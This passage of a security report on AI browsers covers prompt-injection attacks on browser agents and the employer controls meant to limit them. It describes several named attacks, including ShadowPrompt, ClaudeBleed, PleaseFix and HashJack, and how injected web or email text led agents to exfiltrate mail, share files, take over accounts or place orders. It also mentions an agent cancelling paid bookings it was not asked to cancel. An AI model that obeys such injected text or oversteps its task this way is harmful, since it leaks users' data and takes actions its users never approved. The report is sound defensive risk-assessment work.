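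Vendors can't count attacks that their systems fail to recognise, so somebody also has to look for attacks that succeeded unnoticed. Researchers could sign agents in to dummy accounts containing traceable fake data, send them to ordinary forums and shops, and watch for the data to turn up elsewhere. An employer could run a smaller check by comparing what employees asked for with what its agents did in a random sample of sessions.

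## Blocking, restricting and supervising AI browsers

Employers have to decide what to do about AI browsers before anyone knows how often prompt injection attacks succeed. They can keep the browsers off company computers, limit what the browsers' agents can access, or have employees check what the agents do.

### Gartner's advice to block

In December 2025, the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers until they can manage the risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists its reasons, some of which would remain even if a browser resisted every prompt injection. Besides indirect prompt injection, Gartner worried about company data going to the vendor's cloud service, agents booking the wrong flights, phishing sites tricking agents into giving up passwords, and employees having agents complete their security training.

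Dennis Xu, a Gartner analyst, repeated the advice in January 2026 in Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*. He advised companies to block the browsers now and run pilots once the technology is more secure and reliable. He said pilot users should know AI well, keep to low-risk tasks without sensitive data, watch the agent work and stop it if it behaves oddly. Gartner adds in its report that organisations with a low tolerance for risk may need to block the browsers for longer.

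Gartner does not appear to have changed this advice publicly during 2026. In February it published a guide to secure enterprise browsers, which employers manage centrally. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Gartner® Market Guide for Secure Enterprise Browsers* (2026) quotes Gartner's forecast that 25% of organisations will use one to supplement their remote access tools by 2028, up from about 10%. The forecast covers managed browsers in general, so it doesn't contradict the advice to block AI browsers. However, one circumstance behind the advice has changed, because Google and Perplexity now offer some central management. Xu had told companies to have pilot users adjust their own security settings until it became available.

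The usual objection to a ban is that employees will use AI browsers anyway, where the security team can't see them. In ITPro's *Are AI browsers a golden opportunity for business*, the analyst Francis Fabrizi and Rob T Lee of the SANS Institute both argue that bans increase this "shadow AI". They give no figures, but the surveys make the objection plausible, since many companies have found agents running without approval and few can detect them on employees' devices. A written policy alone would be a weak ban. Software that stops employees installing AI browsers is stronger, but it doesn't cover their own laptops. To keep AI browsers on those laptops out of its mail and other systems, the company also has to refuse sign-ins from personal devices.

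It is also unclear what a company should block. Gartner defines an AI browser as one with an AI sidebar and an agent that can act for the user. Thurrott's *Gartner* points out that Microsoft Edge, which comes free with Windows, already meets this definition, and that Chrome is becoming an AI browser too. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) objects that a ban misses the agents already built into mainstream workplace products. According to Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, Chrome allows its Gemini assistant by default. A company could therefore block Comet and Atlas by name and still have an AI assistant in the browser its employees normally use.

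### Approving an agent like an extension

A company that allows AI browsers may put them through its usual check for browser extensions, which covers the permissions requested, the vendor and any known flaws. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) argues that most teams do this, and that this check ignores the authority the agent has while it works. Borah works for Akto, which sells security for AI agents, and has no survey to support "most".

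His examples from Claude's Chrome extension are more persuasive. ShadowPrompt, disclosed in March 2026, let any website send prompts to the extension as though the user had typed them. The extension trusted every subdomain of claude.ai, and one hosted another company's CAPTCHA component with a flaw that let attackers run their own script. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.41. In ClaudeBleed, the malicious extension needed no declared permissions to give Claude orders, so checking its permissions would have revealed nothing wrong.

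At the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference, researchers disclosed PleaseFix, a class of attacks that affected five AI browsers. Borah reports that a single request to Claude in Chrome to summarise an inbox led to the theft of Gmail messages, the sharing of the victim's Google Drive, and the takeover of their Slack, X and Claude accounts. A team that tracks known flaws would have recorded each fix and considered the product safe again, even though the agent could still act in the employee's mail, source code and cloud accounts.

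Borah also cites an attack success rate of 11.2% for the extension, well above Anthropic's later results for Opus 5, but his main advice doesn't depend on that figure. Like David C, he advises teams to plan for the worst a hijacked agent could do. He also tells them to remove any access it doesn't need. The extension check still helps catch old versions, but the team also needs a list of the accounts in which the agent can act.

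### Browsing without company accounts

Trail of Bits recommends that vendors run an agent's tools in a separate browser instance, or in a minimal browser engine, with no access to the user's cookies, history or stored data. An employer can get much of the same protection by giving the agent its own browser profile that isn't signed in to anything. Even if an injection in a forum comment gets the agent to open company mail, the agent will reach only a login page.

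The separate profile doesn't prevent false summaries, and the agent can still leak whatever the employee types or pastes into the chat. The team also needs to check that the profile has no saved passwords, since an agent may use them to sign in. It needs to check whether single sign-on signs new profiles in automatically on company computers, and whether an agent on the company's network can open internal pages that don't require a login.

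This rule prevents the agent from doing any work that needs the employee's accounts. One of Google's own examples, an agent that signs in to several billing sites and reconciles the invoices, would be impossible. Trail of Bits suggests having users sign in again inside the agent's profile when a task requires it. That takes extra effort and exposes the account for as long as the session lasts.

### Lists of permitted sites

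An employer can also limit the agent to a list of permitted sites. This keeps it away from pages that an attacker owns, but not from text that an attacker has posted on a permitted site. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) points out that every wiki page, comment field and third-party widget on an approved domain could carry an injection. *What It Is, Not What It Says* cites research that found third-party components on 92% of web pages.

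Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to post anything. Infosecurity Magazine describes HashJack, an attack found by Cato Networks, in which the instructions are part of a link to a genuine website. Because the link leads to a permitted site, the allowlist doesn't block it.

An agent restricted to a list of approved sites can't open the special test pages where most published benchmarks put their attacks, so a team could wrongly conclude that the agent resisted attacks it never loaded. Chen and colleagues built a tool that avoids this by inserting test attacks into pages from approved sites as the agent loads them.

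A list of permitted sites works best for a narrow task on sites where strangers can't post, such as checking a tax authority's guidance. For general research, employees would constantly need new sites added. A list of forbidden sites is often more practical, because a company knows where its payroll, mail and customer records are. If the list blocks the company's mail site, no injection on a forum can make the agent read mail there.

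### Asking the employee first

Many products have the agent ask for confirmation before it does something consequential. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes three such checks in Google's browser. Chrome asks before the agent opens sensitive sites on a fixed list, such as banks. It also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password, which the model never sees. Finally, the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential acts. This last check is weaker because software has to recognise that an action is consequential, and it can get this wrong.

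Borah describes three ways approval fails. Employees who see too many requests switch to a mode without them. An agent may depart from the plan the user approved, as Claude's extension did in Zenity Labs' test. In the ClaudeBleed attack, the malicious extension approved the requests itself and altered the page so that Claude misidentified what it was approving. Borah says that when software can give the approval, the approval step only logs actions and doesn't control them.

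He has no figures on how quickly people tire of approving requests, so an employer would have to measure this in a pilot, for example by counting how many requests employees approve within a second or two. Trail of Bits considered showing users the exact text that goes to the model, but expects them to accept long documents without reading them. A short message and its recipient are much easier to check, which favours asking for approval when the agent is about to send something.

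An employer can put a stronger check in its own systems. Borah recommends step-up authentication, which requires users to prove their identity again before a sensitive action. If the payroll system requires a touch on a physical security key before each change, neither the agent nor a rogue extension can approve a change alone, though an inattentive employee can still approve it by touching the key.

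### Chrome's limits on origins

An origin is roughly one website, or more exactly the combination of a web address's scheme, host name and port number. Parker describes a design in which Chrome limits each task to relevant origins:

1. The planning model, which reads web pages and so may have been fooled, proposes an origin.
2. A separate gating function, which sees no untrusted web content, decides whether the origin is relevant to the user's task.
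3. Chrome puts relevant origins into a read-only set or a set where the agent can also click and type.
4. The browser withholds content from any other origin, including content in embedded frames.

Suppose an employee asks for a summary of a forum thread, and a comment in it contains an instruction to open company mail. The gating function should reject the mail site as irrelevant. Another model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It sees only a description of the action, so text on the page can't reach it directly. Chrome also stops the agent from opening web addresses that the model has made up, because they could contain stolen data.

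The design protects less when the task involves both sites. If the employee asks the agent to answer a forum question using information from an email, both origins are relevant and data can legitimately pass between them. The first version also tracked only the origins where the agent can click and type, not the read-only set included in the design. In *Future Mode Part 2* (August 2026), Berschadski wrote that Chrome limits agents to origins strictly relevant to the task, but did not say whether the read-only set was now in use. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives an attack success rate.

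*What It Is, Not What It Says* identifies another gap. Chrome can hide an unrelated company's frame, but when that company's script writes text directly into the main page, the browser treats the text as the site's own. In a crawl of 1,270 pages, the browser misattributed 58.7% of third-party elements this way. The paper proposes INTACT, a system that records which script wrote each element and shows the model one element at a time. In tests, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planner, and none of those got further than a request for the user's consent. A conventional planner let through 73.1%. INTACT disrupted 3.7% of tasks. But it trusts whatever a site's own server delivers, so it would not treat a forum comment as third-party content or ask for consent on that basis.

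### Counting origins or tracking data

Trail of Bits proposes a simpler rule for vendors. The browser keeps a list of the origins of every page and file that has entered the chat:

- With no origins on the list, the agent can make requests freely.
- With one origin, it can make requests only to that origin.
- With several, it can't make any, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

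An agent that has read a forum thread could reply on the forum but not open company mail. If mail and forum text were both in the chat, it could do neither. The rule is hard for injected text to bypass because it doesn't require anyone to judge whether text is malicious. However, it allows leaks within one site, such as from private messages to a public reply. If the only page in the chat belongs to an attacker, the agent can also send that attacker anything the employee has typed.

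The rule would prevent much of what people want an AI browser to do. For example, after opening one supplier's website, the agent couldn't open a second to compare prices. Trail of Bits presents the rule as a long-term idea that needs more research.

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into the open-source browser BrowserOS, is less strict. It labels each piece of data with its origin. If the agent summarises the data or calculates something from it, the result inherits the label. Before the agent writes text on a page with a different origin, SOPGuard pauses and shows a pop-up that names both origins and lets the user approve or deny the action.

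In tests on SOPBench, this cut the rate of leaks from one site to another to zero. The agent took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, with no statistically significant drop in task completion. The researchers also tested five detectors that look for injected text instead, but none combined few missed attacks with few false alarms. WebSentinel missed almost no attacks but flagged 6% to 44% of clean pages, depending on the type of site.

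The zero result doesn't rule out leaks. SOPGuard counts a transfer as authorised once the user approves it, so an employee who clicks "approve" without reading can still leak data. The labels also depend on the agent's own model to identify which earlier data it used. With the two stronger models, the labels closely matched those of human annotators, but SOPBench's attacks are designed only to make an agent leak data. An attacker who knew about SOPGuard might also try to make the agent mislabel it.

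Wang and colleagues rejected labelling every output with every origin in the history, because it would cause too many false alarms. Trail of Bits accepts those false alarms in its rule. An employer choosing between such products would have to decide whether fewer interruptions justify relying on the model to identify where its text came from.

### The Rule of Two

Employers can apply Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, without new software. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as human approval.

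An AI browser signed in to company mail can access private data, reads untrusted input and can send data out. Blocking it from sending data out is hard, because even opening a web address can transmit data. Removing untrusted input means limiting the agent to internal pages that outsiders can't write to, which rules out the mailbox, since anyone can send an email. For most employers, the practical choices are therefore to keep the agent out of company accounts or to supervise it. An agent with only two of these properties can still cause harm, for instance by posting something embarrassing.

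### What administrators can set

Google has three policies for auto browse, the Chrome feature that lets Gemini act on pages. One turns it on or off, one lists the sites where it may act, and one lists the sites where it may not. Morales says in *Comet Policies and Controls* that Perplexity's Comet browser accepts more than 500 Chromium policies, including lists of allowed and blocked sites. These lists appear to apply to the whole browser. That may suit a company that gives employees Comet for agent tasks and has them use another browser for payroll.

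| Limit | What an employer can do now |
|---|---|
| Turning the agent off | Set it in Chrome, separately for the Gemini assistant and auto browse |
| Permitted and forbidden sites | Set them for Chrome's agent, or for Comet as a whole |
| Separate profile without company accounts | Set it up with ordinary device management |
| Confirmations and origin limits in Chrome | Rely on Google's design; the three auto browse policies don't adjust them |
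| Trail of Bits' origin rule | Ask vendors for it |
| SOPGuard | Try the research code in BrowserOS |
| Rule of Two | Use it to decide which accounts and sites to allow |

The Next Web's *Google wants Chrome to be your AI colleague* reports that administrators can also choose which groups of users get each AI feature, so a company could allow auto browse for researchers but not for the finance team. Berschadski adds that Chrome Enterprise Premium applies a company's data-loss rules to agents as well as people. The rules stop an agent from exporting data that the employee isn't allowed to export, but they don't protect data that the employee is free to send.

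Google announced in April 2026 that eligible Workspace users in the US could use auto browse, but in May its help page for administrators still said that managed users could not. A team should check its own administration console before it relies on a setting for auto browse, Atlas, Edge or Claude's extension.

### Logs that separate the agent from the employee

After an incident, an investigator has to work out which clicks were the employee's and which were the AI browser's, and the mail system's log can't show this. Borah points out that there is also no unusual login to trigger an alert.

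The browser can record whether the employee or the agent took an action. Chrome lists the agent's steps in a work log that the employee can watch, and Berschadski writes that Chrome History marks pages the agent opened in the background as agent actions. Administrators can also see use of Gemini in Chrome in Google's reports and its Security Investigation Tool, according to Google's *Gemini in Chrome will soon be generally available* (2025). However, evidence that an employee used Gemini on the morning an email was forwarded does not establish whether the employee or the agent forwarded it.

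Borah recommends logging every prompt, every tool call and everything the tools return. For an AI browser, a useful record would contain:

- the employee's request, in full
- the text of each page the agent read, with its address and the time
- each click, entry and message, marked as the agent's or the employee's
- each confirmation, including what the employee saw and how they answered

The team can then match the times against the mail system's log. A separate account for the agent would make this easier, because the log would show which actions were the agent's. The company could also give that account fewer rights, such as access to only one shared mailbox.

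Keeping these records conflicts with part of Gartner's advice. Xu tells companies to have pilot users regularly delete stored histories and memories to reduce the risk of leaks, but this may also delete the only evidence of an attack. A company can avoid this by first copying the records to a central store that few people can read.

An organisation can use a simple exercise to check whether its logs distinguish an agent's actions from an employee's. An employee opens one message in a test mailbox and has the agent open another, and a colleague who didn't watch tries to tell from the logs which message the agent opened.

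## Rating the risk with an attack tree

An organisation choosing between these controls needs to know how much each one would lower its own risk. It can't learn this from threat catalogues or vendors' test scores, because neither accounts for what its agents can reach. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for rating the risk of one AI agent in one organisation. MATRA stands for Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment, and the method adapts a general NIST guide to risk assessment. It relies on attack trees, diagrams that break one harmful outcome into the steps and alternative routes that lead to it.

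### From assets to a rating

The first stage is system analysis. The team collects the architecture documents, settings and source code it can get, and draws a data-flow diagram that shows which assets need protecting and how data can reach them.

In the second stage, impact assessment, the team lists possible attackers and keeps those with a credible motive and a way to reach the system. It then asks the system's owner how bad it would be if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The owner answers low, moderate or high, where high means major disruption or heavy losses, with slow or impossible recovery. The team turns the answers into impact scenarios, each naming an asset and a specific harm, such as the theft of customer records from the main database.

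The team then builds a tree with an impact scenario at the top. Below it are the objectives, all of which the attacker must achieve. To steal data through an agent, for instance, an attacker has to manipulate the model and get the data out. Under each objective the team lists techniques from catalogues such as ATLAS, and under each technique the routes that exist in this system, such as an injection in a support email.

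Finally, the team rates every route. It compares the attacker's capability with the skill the route requires. The fit is high if the attacker is capable enough, moderate if they fall one grade short, and low if they fall two grades short. The team also estimates how likely the route is to succeed against existing controls. A table combines the two judgements into a likelihood:

| Fit between attacker and route | Low chance of success | Moderate chance | High chance |
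|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Within each objective, the team takes the likeliest route, because an attacker will choose the easiest one. Across objectives, it takes the least likely, because they all have to succeed. If ℓ(*v*) is the likelihood of route *v* and *I* is the impact, the scenario's likelihood *L* and risk *R* are:

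*L* = minimum over objectives of (maximum over routes *v* of ℓ(*v*))

*R* = *L* × *I*

Low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, so the risk runs from 1 (very low) to 9 (very high).

### A malicious customer's email

Van hamme and colleagues try the method on OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. In their example, a developer with a small online booking business uses it to query the customer database and answer support emails. The developer gives it instructions through the messaging app Telegram.

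A malicious customer with little technical capability hides instructions in an attachment to a support email. The agent reads the instructions while handling the request, looks up other customers' records and sends them out. The impact is high because disclosing personal data has regulatory consequences.

With the default settings, both objectives are rated high, so the risk is 3 × 3 = 9. Running the agent's command-line tool in a sandbox with no network connection blocks one way to send the records out, but the risk stays at 9 because other ways don't pass through the sandbox. The agent's messaging tool runs outside it and can still email the records. The agent can also put the records into the web address of an image in its Telegram reply. Telegram fetches the image automatically, which delivers the records to the attacker's server.

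The risk falls to 3 once the developer also restricts whom the agent can email and uses software to remove data-carrying links from the agent's replies before they reach Telegram.

| Controls | Manipulating the model | Getting the data out | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | High | High | High | 9 |
| Network sandbox | High | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox, restricted recipients and cleaned links | High | Low | High | 3 |

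### Where to spend the effort

The injection step is rated high in every row because the agent's job includes reading customers' emails. The developer can't block those emails without giving up the feature, and can't count on a filter to catch every attack. *AutoPI* (2026) cites tests of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to the defences got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

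The scenario is only as likely as its least likely objective, so the developer needs to lower the likelihood of just one of the two. A filter that lowered the injection step to moderate would cut the risk from 9 to 6, while closing the ways out would cut it to 3. The company should therefore spend first on the objective it can bring all the way down, which usually means limiting what the agent can do. But it has to deal with every way out, because the rating depends on the easiest one left.

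Limits on the agent also help when there is no attacker. In another scenario, the developer asks OpenClaw to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, and it cancels the paid ones too. Van hamme and colleagues rate this risk at 6. Giving the agent read-only access to the database lowers the rating to 3, whereas an injection filter would make no difference.

MATRA doesn't include the cost of controls. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) adds it in a study of a healthcare assistant. The study attaches each control to the attack step it makes harder, gives it a cost level, and recalculates how easy the whole attack path is to exploit. A team can then compare sets of controls that fit the same budget. Many of the attack paths ran through a few shared points, where one control could weaken several attacks. In an AI browser, the employee's logged-in sessions are probably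 the most important shared point.

### When the attack starts from a web page

Van hamme and colleagues also rate an attack from a web page. A competitor plants instructions on a page that the developer asks the agent to research, and the agent runs a database query so demanding that the booking site stops working for everyone. The risk is 9 by default and falls to 3 with limits on the time, cost and number of connections that queries can use. The injection step is again still rated high.

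The web page and the email get identical ratings, but a customer can send an email straight to the agent, while someone who plants text on a page has to wait for an agent to open it. MATRA doesn't capture this difference well, because the team considers who could plausibly target the system when it selects attackers, and afterwards rates each route only on skill and controls.

A team could deal with this by adding a third objective, that the agent reads the attacker's text. It could base the rating on which sites employees visit with the agent and on how much injected text researchers find on the web. The team should be cautious about choosing "low", because that would cap the whole scenario at 3. Injected comments are rare across the web, but an attacker targeting this company can pick a forum its engineers read every day.

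The injection step's rating doesn't always have to stay high. A support agent must read strangers' emails, but a team could justify a lower rating for an AI browser restricted to sites where outsiders can't post.

It is harder to stop data from leaving through an AI browser than through OpenClaw, so many employers will find it easier to keep the agent out of the accounts that hold the data. In the attack tree, this means adding access to the data as a separate objective, whose rating the employer can then reduce to low.

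### How far to trust the number

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihoods depend on expert judgement. They keep the scales coarse and record a rating for each part of the tree so that others can check it.

In the email case, the final risk depends on how much skill the attack is judged to require. In the combination table, an effective control lowers a route to low only if the attacker's fit is moderate or lower. For a customer with low capability, the route must therefore require at least moderate skill. But the paper also says the attack needs no technical sophistication beyond a convincing message. If a team took this to mean low skill, the fit would be high, the blocked routes would be rated moderate, and the final risk would be 6 instead of 3.

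Two analysts could also rate the injection step differently from the same evidence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), whose authors include researchers at Gray Swan and Meta, reports a public competition in which 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. At 0.5%, a single email is unlikely to succeed, but a customer who sent one every day for a year would have about an 84% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. The team should therefore state the number of attempts and the period its rating assumes.

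Multiplying the grades can mislead too. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that low, moderate and high only put things in order, so arithmetic on them has no defined meaning. A fall from 9 to 3 does not mean the risk has dropped by two-thirds. Grades can also reverse the true order. In one of Krisper's examples, one vehicle leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. A US military risk matrix would arguably rate the second leak worse, although the first vehicle loses 52.5 pounds a week.

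Krisper would replace such matrices with estimated ranges and probabilities. Few companies have the data to estimate how often a web page will hijack an agent, so their ranges would be very wide. Unlike a rating of "high", a wide range would at least show how uncertain the estimate is.

MATRA's rule for combining routes is another shortcut. To find the most likely attack, Budde and Stoelinga (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, use the standard method of multiplying the probabilities of all the required steps. If the injection works half the time and getting the data out independently works half the time, the attack succeeds 25% of the time. Taking the minimum would give 50%, which is too high.

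Taking only the most likely route can make the rating too low. Suppose an attacker can try five independent ways of getting data out, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, but taking the most likely route gives 20%. Since the two errors go in opposite directions, readers can't tell from the rating alone whether it is too high or too low.

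Van hamme and colleagues recognise that several moderate routes may add up to more risk than the rule suggests. They advise teams to also consider the full attack surface, which is all the feasible routes together. A simple way to do this is to write the number of open routes beside the rating. In the email case, this would have shown that the sandbox closed one way out even though the risk stayed at 9.

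### Impact first, likelihood second

Microsoft argues against multiplying impact by likelihood. Something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide, so a low likelihood can be falsely reassuring. Microsoft advises teams to prioritise risks by impact and use likelihood to choose the response. A company might rely on human review and manual escalation for rare but severe failures, while frequent ones need automated controls.

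The one-in-a-million example fits a vendor better than an employer. If 500 employees each give an AI browser 40 tasks a day, a one-in-a-million failure will happen about once every 50 working days. In a firm of ten people who each give it ten tasks a day, it will happen about once in 40 years. These averages assume that failures happen at random, so they don't apply when an attacker targets the small firm.

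With all the controls in place, MATRA rates the malicious email 3, the same as a harm that is very likely but minor. But under Microsoft's advice the email would remain a high priority, because the theft of the records would be as damaging as before. Given the lower likelihood, the developer might review unusual database lookups by hand.

Microsoft's approach is better at keeping a severe threat on the list. However, impact alone often can't rank threats, since eight of the nine OpenClaw scenarios have a high impact. A team can sort threats by impact first, then by likelihood within each impact grade.

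### OWASP's scoring system

OWASP has a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the version described here in March. It starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, and adds points for what the agent can do. The assessor gives 0, 0.5 or 1 to each of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and memory that lasts between sessions. The formula is:

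AIVSS = (*C* + (10 − *C*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

Here *C* is the CVSS score and *F* is the sum of the ten factors. *T* runs from 0.5 for a theoretical flaw to 1 for one that attackers already exploit. *M* is 1 without effective mitigations and 0.67 with strong, tested ones.

In OWASP's example of prompt injection, an attacker gradually steers a long-running assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1, but with *F* at 6.5, *T* at 0.97 and no mitigations, the final score is 7.1 (high). OWASP advises that when most of a score comes from the agent's capabilities, restricting the agent will help more than patching the flaw. If the assistant's owner turned off memory between sessions, the memory factor would fall from 1 to 0.5 and the final score to 6.7 (medium).

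AIVSS can therefore reflect a particular deployment to some extent. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for agents, used an earlier version of AIVSS to score threats separately for each way of deploying the protocol. But the agent's capabilities hardly affect the scores of the most severe flaws. For example, they can add at most 0.6 to a CVSS score of 9.4. Even strong mitigations reduce the score by only a third, a limit that OWASP describes as provisional.

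The AIVSS formula also leaves out some of the information that matters most to an employer, including how often employees open pages where strangers can post and what losing a particular set of records would cost the business. Assessors need detailed knowledge of the agent's architecture and decision-making, which a company that bought an AI browser seldom has. AIVSS is more useful for comparing flaws, or different settings of the same product, than for rating a company's whole risk. OWASP describes the scores as an input to an organisation's risk register.

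A team that records a score should also record the method and version, because both can change the result. In the version that *Beyond the Mandate* used, the formula averaged the two parts, so a threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 could end up at 6.3. In version 0.8, that threat can't score below 8.9 before mitigations. *LLM in the Middle* rated one set of threats with both CVSS and OWASP's older risk rating method. Six were critical under OWASP's method and none under CVSS.

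## A complete threat-model entry for web-page injection

A complete threat-model entry for web-page injection has to cover one product, one group of users and one kind of task. It has to specify which employees are at risk, what they could lose, where the filter should go, and how the company would notice that the filter had failed. An entry such as "Prompt injection. Risk: high. Mitigation: use a filter." is accurate but leaves out all of these details.

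In this invented example, a purchasing clerk at a manufacturer asks an AI browser to compare prices, delivery times and terms for pump parts on three suppliers' web pages. In the same browser, the clerk is signed in to company mail, which contains rival suppliers' confidential bids, and to the ordering system, which stores suppliers' bank details. One of the suppliers has put text on its page for AI agents to read.

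### What published templates record

The closest published entry is in *Execution (AML.TA0005)*, part of the threat model of OpenClaw, the agent that Van hamme and colleagues studied. The entry covers indirect prompt injection and has seven fields: the ATLAS technique, a description, the attack vector, the affected components, current mitigations, residual risk and recommendations. According to the residual risk field, the recommended models mostly respect the markers OpenClaw puts around fetched content, but these markers are "soft guidance" that an adaptive attacker can erode.

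OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a separate document, gives the threat high likelihood, high impact and the second-highest priority. It also links the entry to another one about data theft, so a reader has to combine the two to follow an attack from the web page to the stolen data. Unlike OpenClaw's developers, an employer can find out which accounts each user's agent can reach.

*Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, provides a fuller form called a risk detail record. It has spaces for the source of the threat, the conditions that make an attack possible, the immediate and later effects, the cost of the response, the owner and a follow-up date. It also has spaces for risk ratings before controls, expected after controls, and measured once the controls are in place. Because the form is meant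 for any cybersecurity risk, it has no space for logged-in sessions or the ways data could leave.

AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* recommends writing each threat as one sentence that names the source, what the source needs, what it can do, the effect and the assets harmed. It also recommends at least one control to prevent each threat and one to detect it. In W3C's draft *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), which is for people who write web standards, each threat has a response, labelled as eliminating, reducing, transferring or accepting it. According to the guide, a threat without a response "is not actionable".

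Other published entries are closer to the weak one. FINOS's *Prompt Injection*, from a catalogue for financial companies, defines the attack and lists related capabilities of AI services. Huang's *OpenClaw Threat Model* (2026) gives each threat a severity and a location in the source code, which helps a developer but not a company that can't see the code.

| Template | Accounts in reach | Ways out for data | Ratings | Owner | Test of controls | Review |
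|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST record | Only as affected assets | No | Before, expected and measured | Yes | No | Follow-up date |
| OpenClaw entry | No | In another entry | One, plus residual risk in words | No | No | No |
| AWS | Only as affected assets | No | Priority | The team closest to the application | Yes | Triggering events |
| W3C guide | Only as affected components | No | Optional | No named person | No | When the standard changes |

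The clerk's entry uses parts of all four. It also lists the accounts the agent can use, the people who can write text the agent will read, the routes by which data could leave, the harmful actions that don't require sending data out, and the risks that remain after each control.

### Scope, accounts and attackers

| Field | The clerk's entry |
|---|---|
| Scope and version | Supplier comparisons by four purchasing clerks, using build 14.2 of the AI browser with its agent turned on. Malicious extensions have their own entry. |
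| The organisation's position | Employer. The company controls settings, accounts and working rules, but not the model or its prompt. |
| Assets and logged-in sessions | Company mail, with rival bids; the ordering system, with bank details and orders of up to £20,000 on one clerk's authority; the clerk's request; the comparison itself. |
| Who can write text the agent reads | The suppliers, customers who review their products, and companies that supply advertisements or widgets. |
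| Entry points | Visible and hidden page text, images, PDF price lists, and links that carry text in the address. |
| Trust boundaries crossed | Page to prompt; prompt to browser action; browser to signed-in sites; browser to outside sites. |
| Preconditions | A clerk opens the page with the agent; the company sessions are live in the same browser; the agent can open other sites without asking. |

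The entry needs a version number because a fix may not last. Borah reports that Anthropic partly fixed ClaudeBleed in version 1.0.70 of its Chrome extension, and that researchers got around the fix within a day. An entry that said only "patched" would soon have been misleading. The entry should also record the settings a team finds on its own computers, because published descriptions can conflict. Van hamme and colleagues describe OpenClaw's sandbox as off by default, while OpenClaw's own threat model describes it as the default. The default may have changed, or one description may be wrong.

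The organisation's position determines which controls the team can choose and what it can expect from the vendor. OpenClaw, for instance, doesn't treat a reported prompt injection as a vulnerability unless the attack also gets past a security boundary. If the AI browser's vendor has a similar policy, the company can't count on a fix for every injection its staff report.

The list of assets includes the comparison because Microsoft warns that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness. A supplier could profit from a slanted comparison without accessing any company account. The entry includes the £20,000 limit because that is the most a single false order can cost.

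W3C would be wary of the entry's attacker field. Its guide leaves attackers out of its sample diagram because a team that makes assumptions about their limits may miss attacks it didn't imagine. The clerk's entry partly avoids this problem by listing who can write on the pages, whatever their motives. To rate the risk, the team still has to judge an attacker's capability. It chooses the supplier, who controls a whole page that the clerk has to open and would gain from seeing rival bids.

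The team lists entry points separately from the people who can use them because one control may close some entry points and leave others open. Removing hidden text from web pages, for example, does not stop an injection in a PDF. The boundaries correspond to the four violations Trail of Bits defined for AI browsers.

W3C recommends considering what threat would appear if each assumption were wrong. For preconditions, it is more useful to consider whether the company could make each one false. The company can't stop clerks opening suppliers' pages, since that is the task, but it can keep company sessions out of the browser used to read them.

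### The attack path and the harm

In AWS's format, the main threat reads: "A supplier whose page a clerk will compare can place text there that makes the AI browser send rival bids to the supplier, which weakens the company's bargaining position and exposes its mail." The path has five steps:

1. The clerk asks for a comparison, and the agent opens the three pages.
2. The supplier's text reaches the model along with the clerk's request.
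3. The model takes the text as part of its task and has the browser open company mail.
4. The agent reads the rival bids.
5. The agent enters them in the quotation form on the supplier's website.

Trail of Bits' attacks on Comet show that such a path is realistic, but not that build 14.2 is vulnerable.

A control at any step could break the path, which is the main reason to write the steps out. Step 5 is the hardest to control, because the agent could also put the bids in a web address, an email, a public review or a search query.

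An entry that covered only data theft would miss two other paths the attack could take after step 2. The agent could open the ordering system and place an order or change a supplier's bank details, and no data would have to leave the company. It could also stay on the public pages and recommend the supplier that planted the text.

The head of purchasing rates the impact, because purchasing would bear most of the loss. Leaked bids and changed bank details are rated high, and a slanted comparison is rated moderate. Quinn and colleagues advise recording later effects as well as immediate ones, since a data theft may disrupt nothing at first. Here the immediate effects would be a misdirected payment and the cost of an investigation. Later, suppliers who learned that their bids had leaked might stop bidding.

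### The rating before controls

The team uses the MATRA scales, where low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3. It rates the supplier's capability as moderate because the supplier could hire a web developer and adapt a published attack. The team thinks writing effective injected text also takes moderate skill, so the fit between attacker and attack is high. Published test results vary widely and none is for this build, so the team rates the chance of success as moderate. In the MATRA table, a high fit and a moderate chance of success give a high likelihood that the model follows the injected text.

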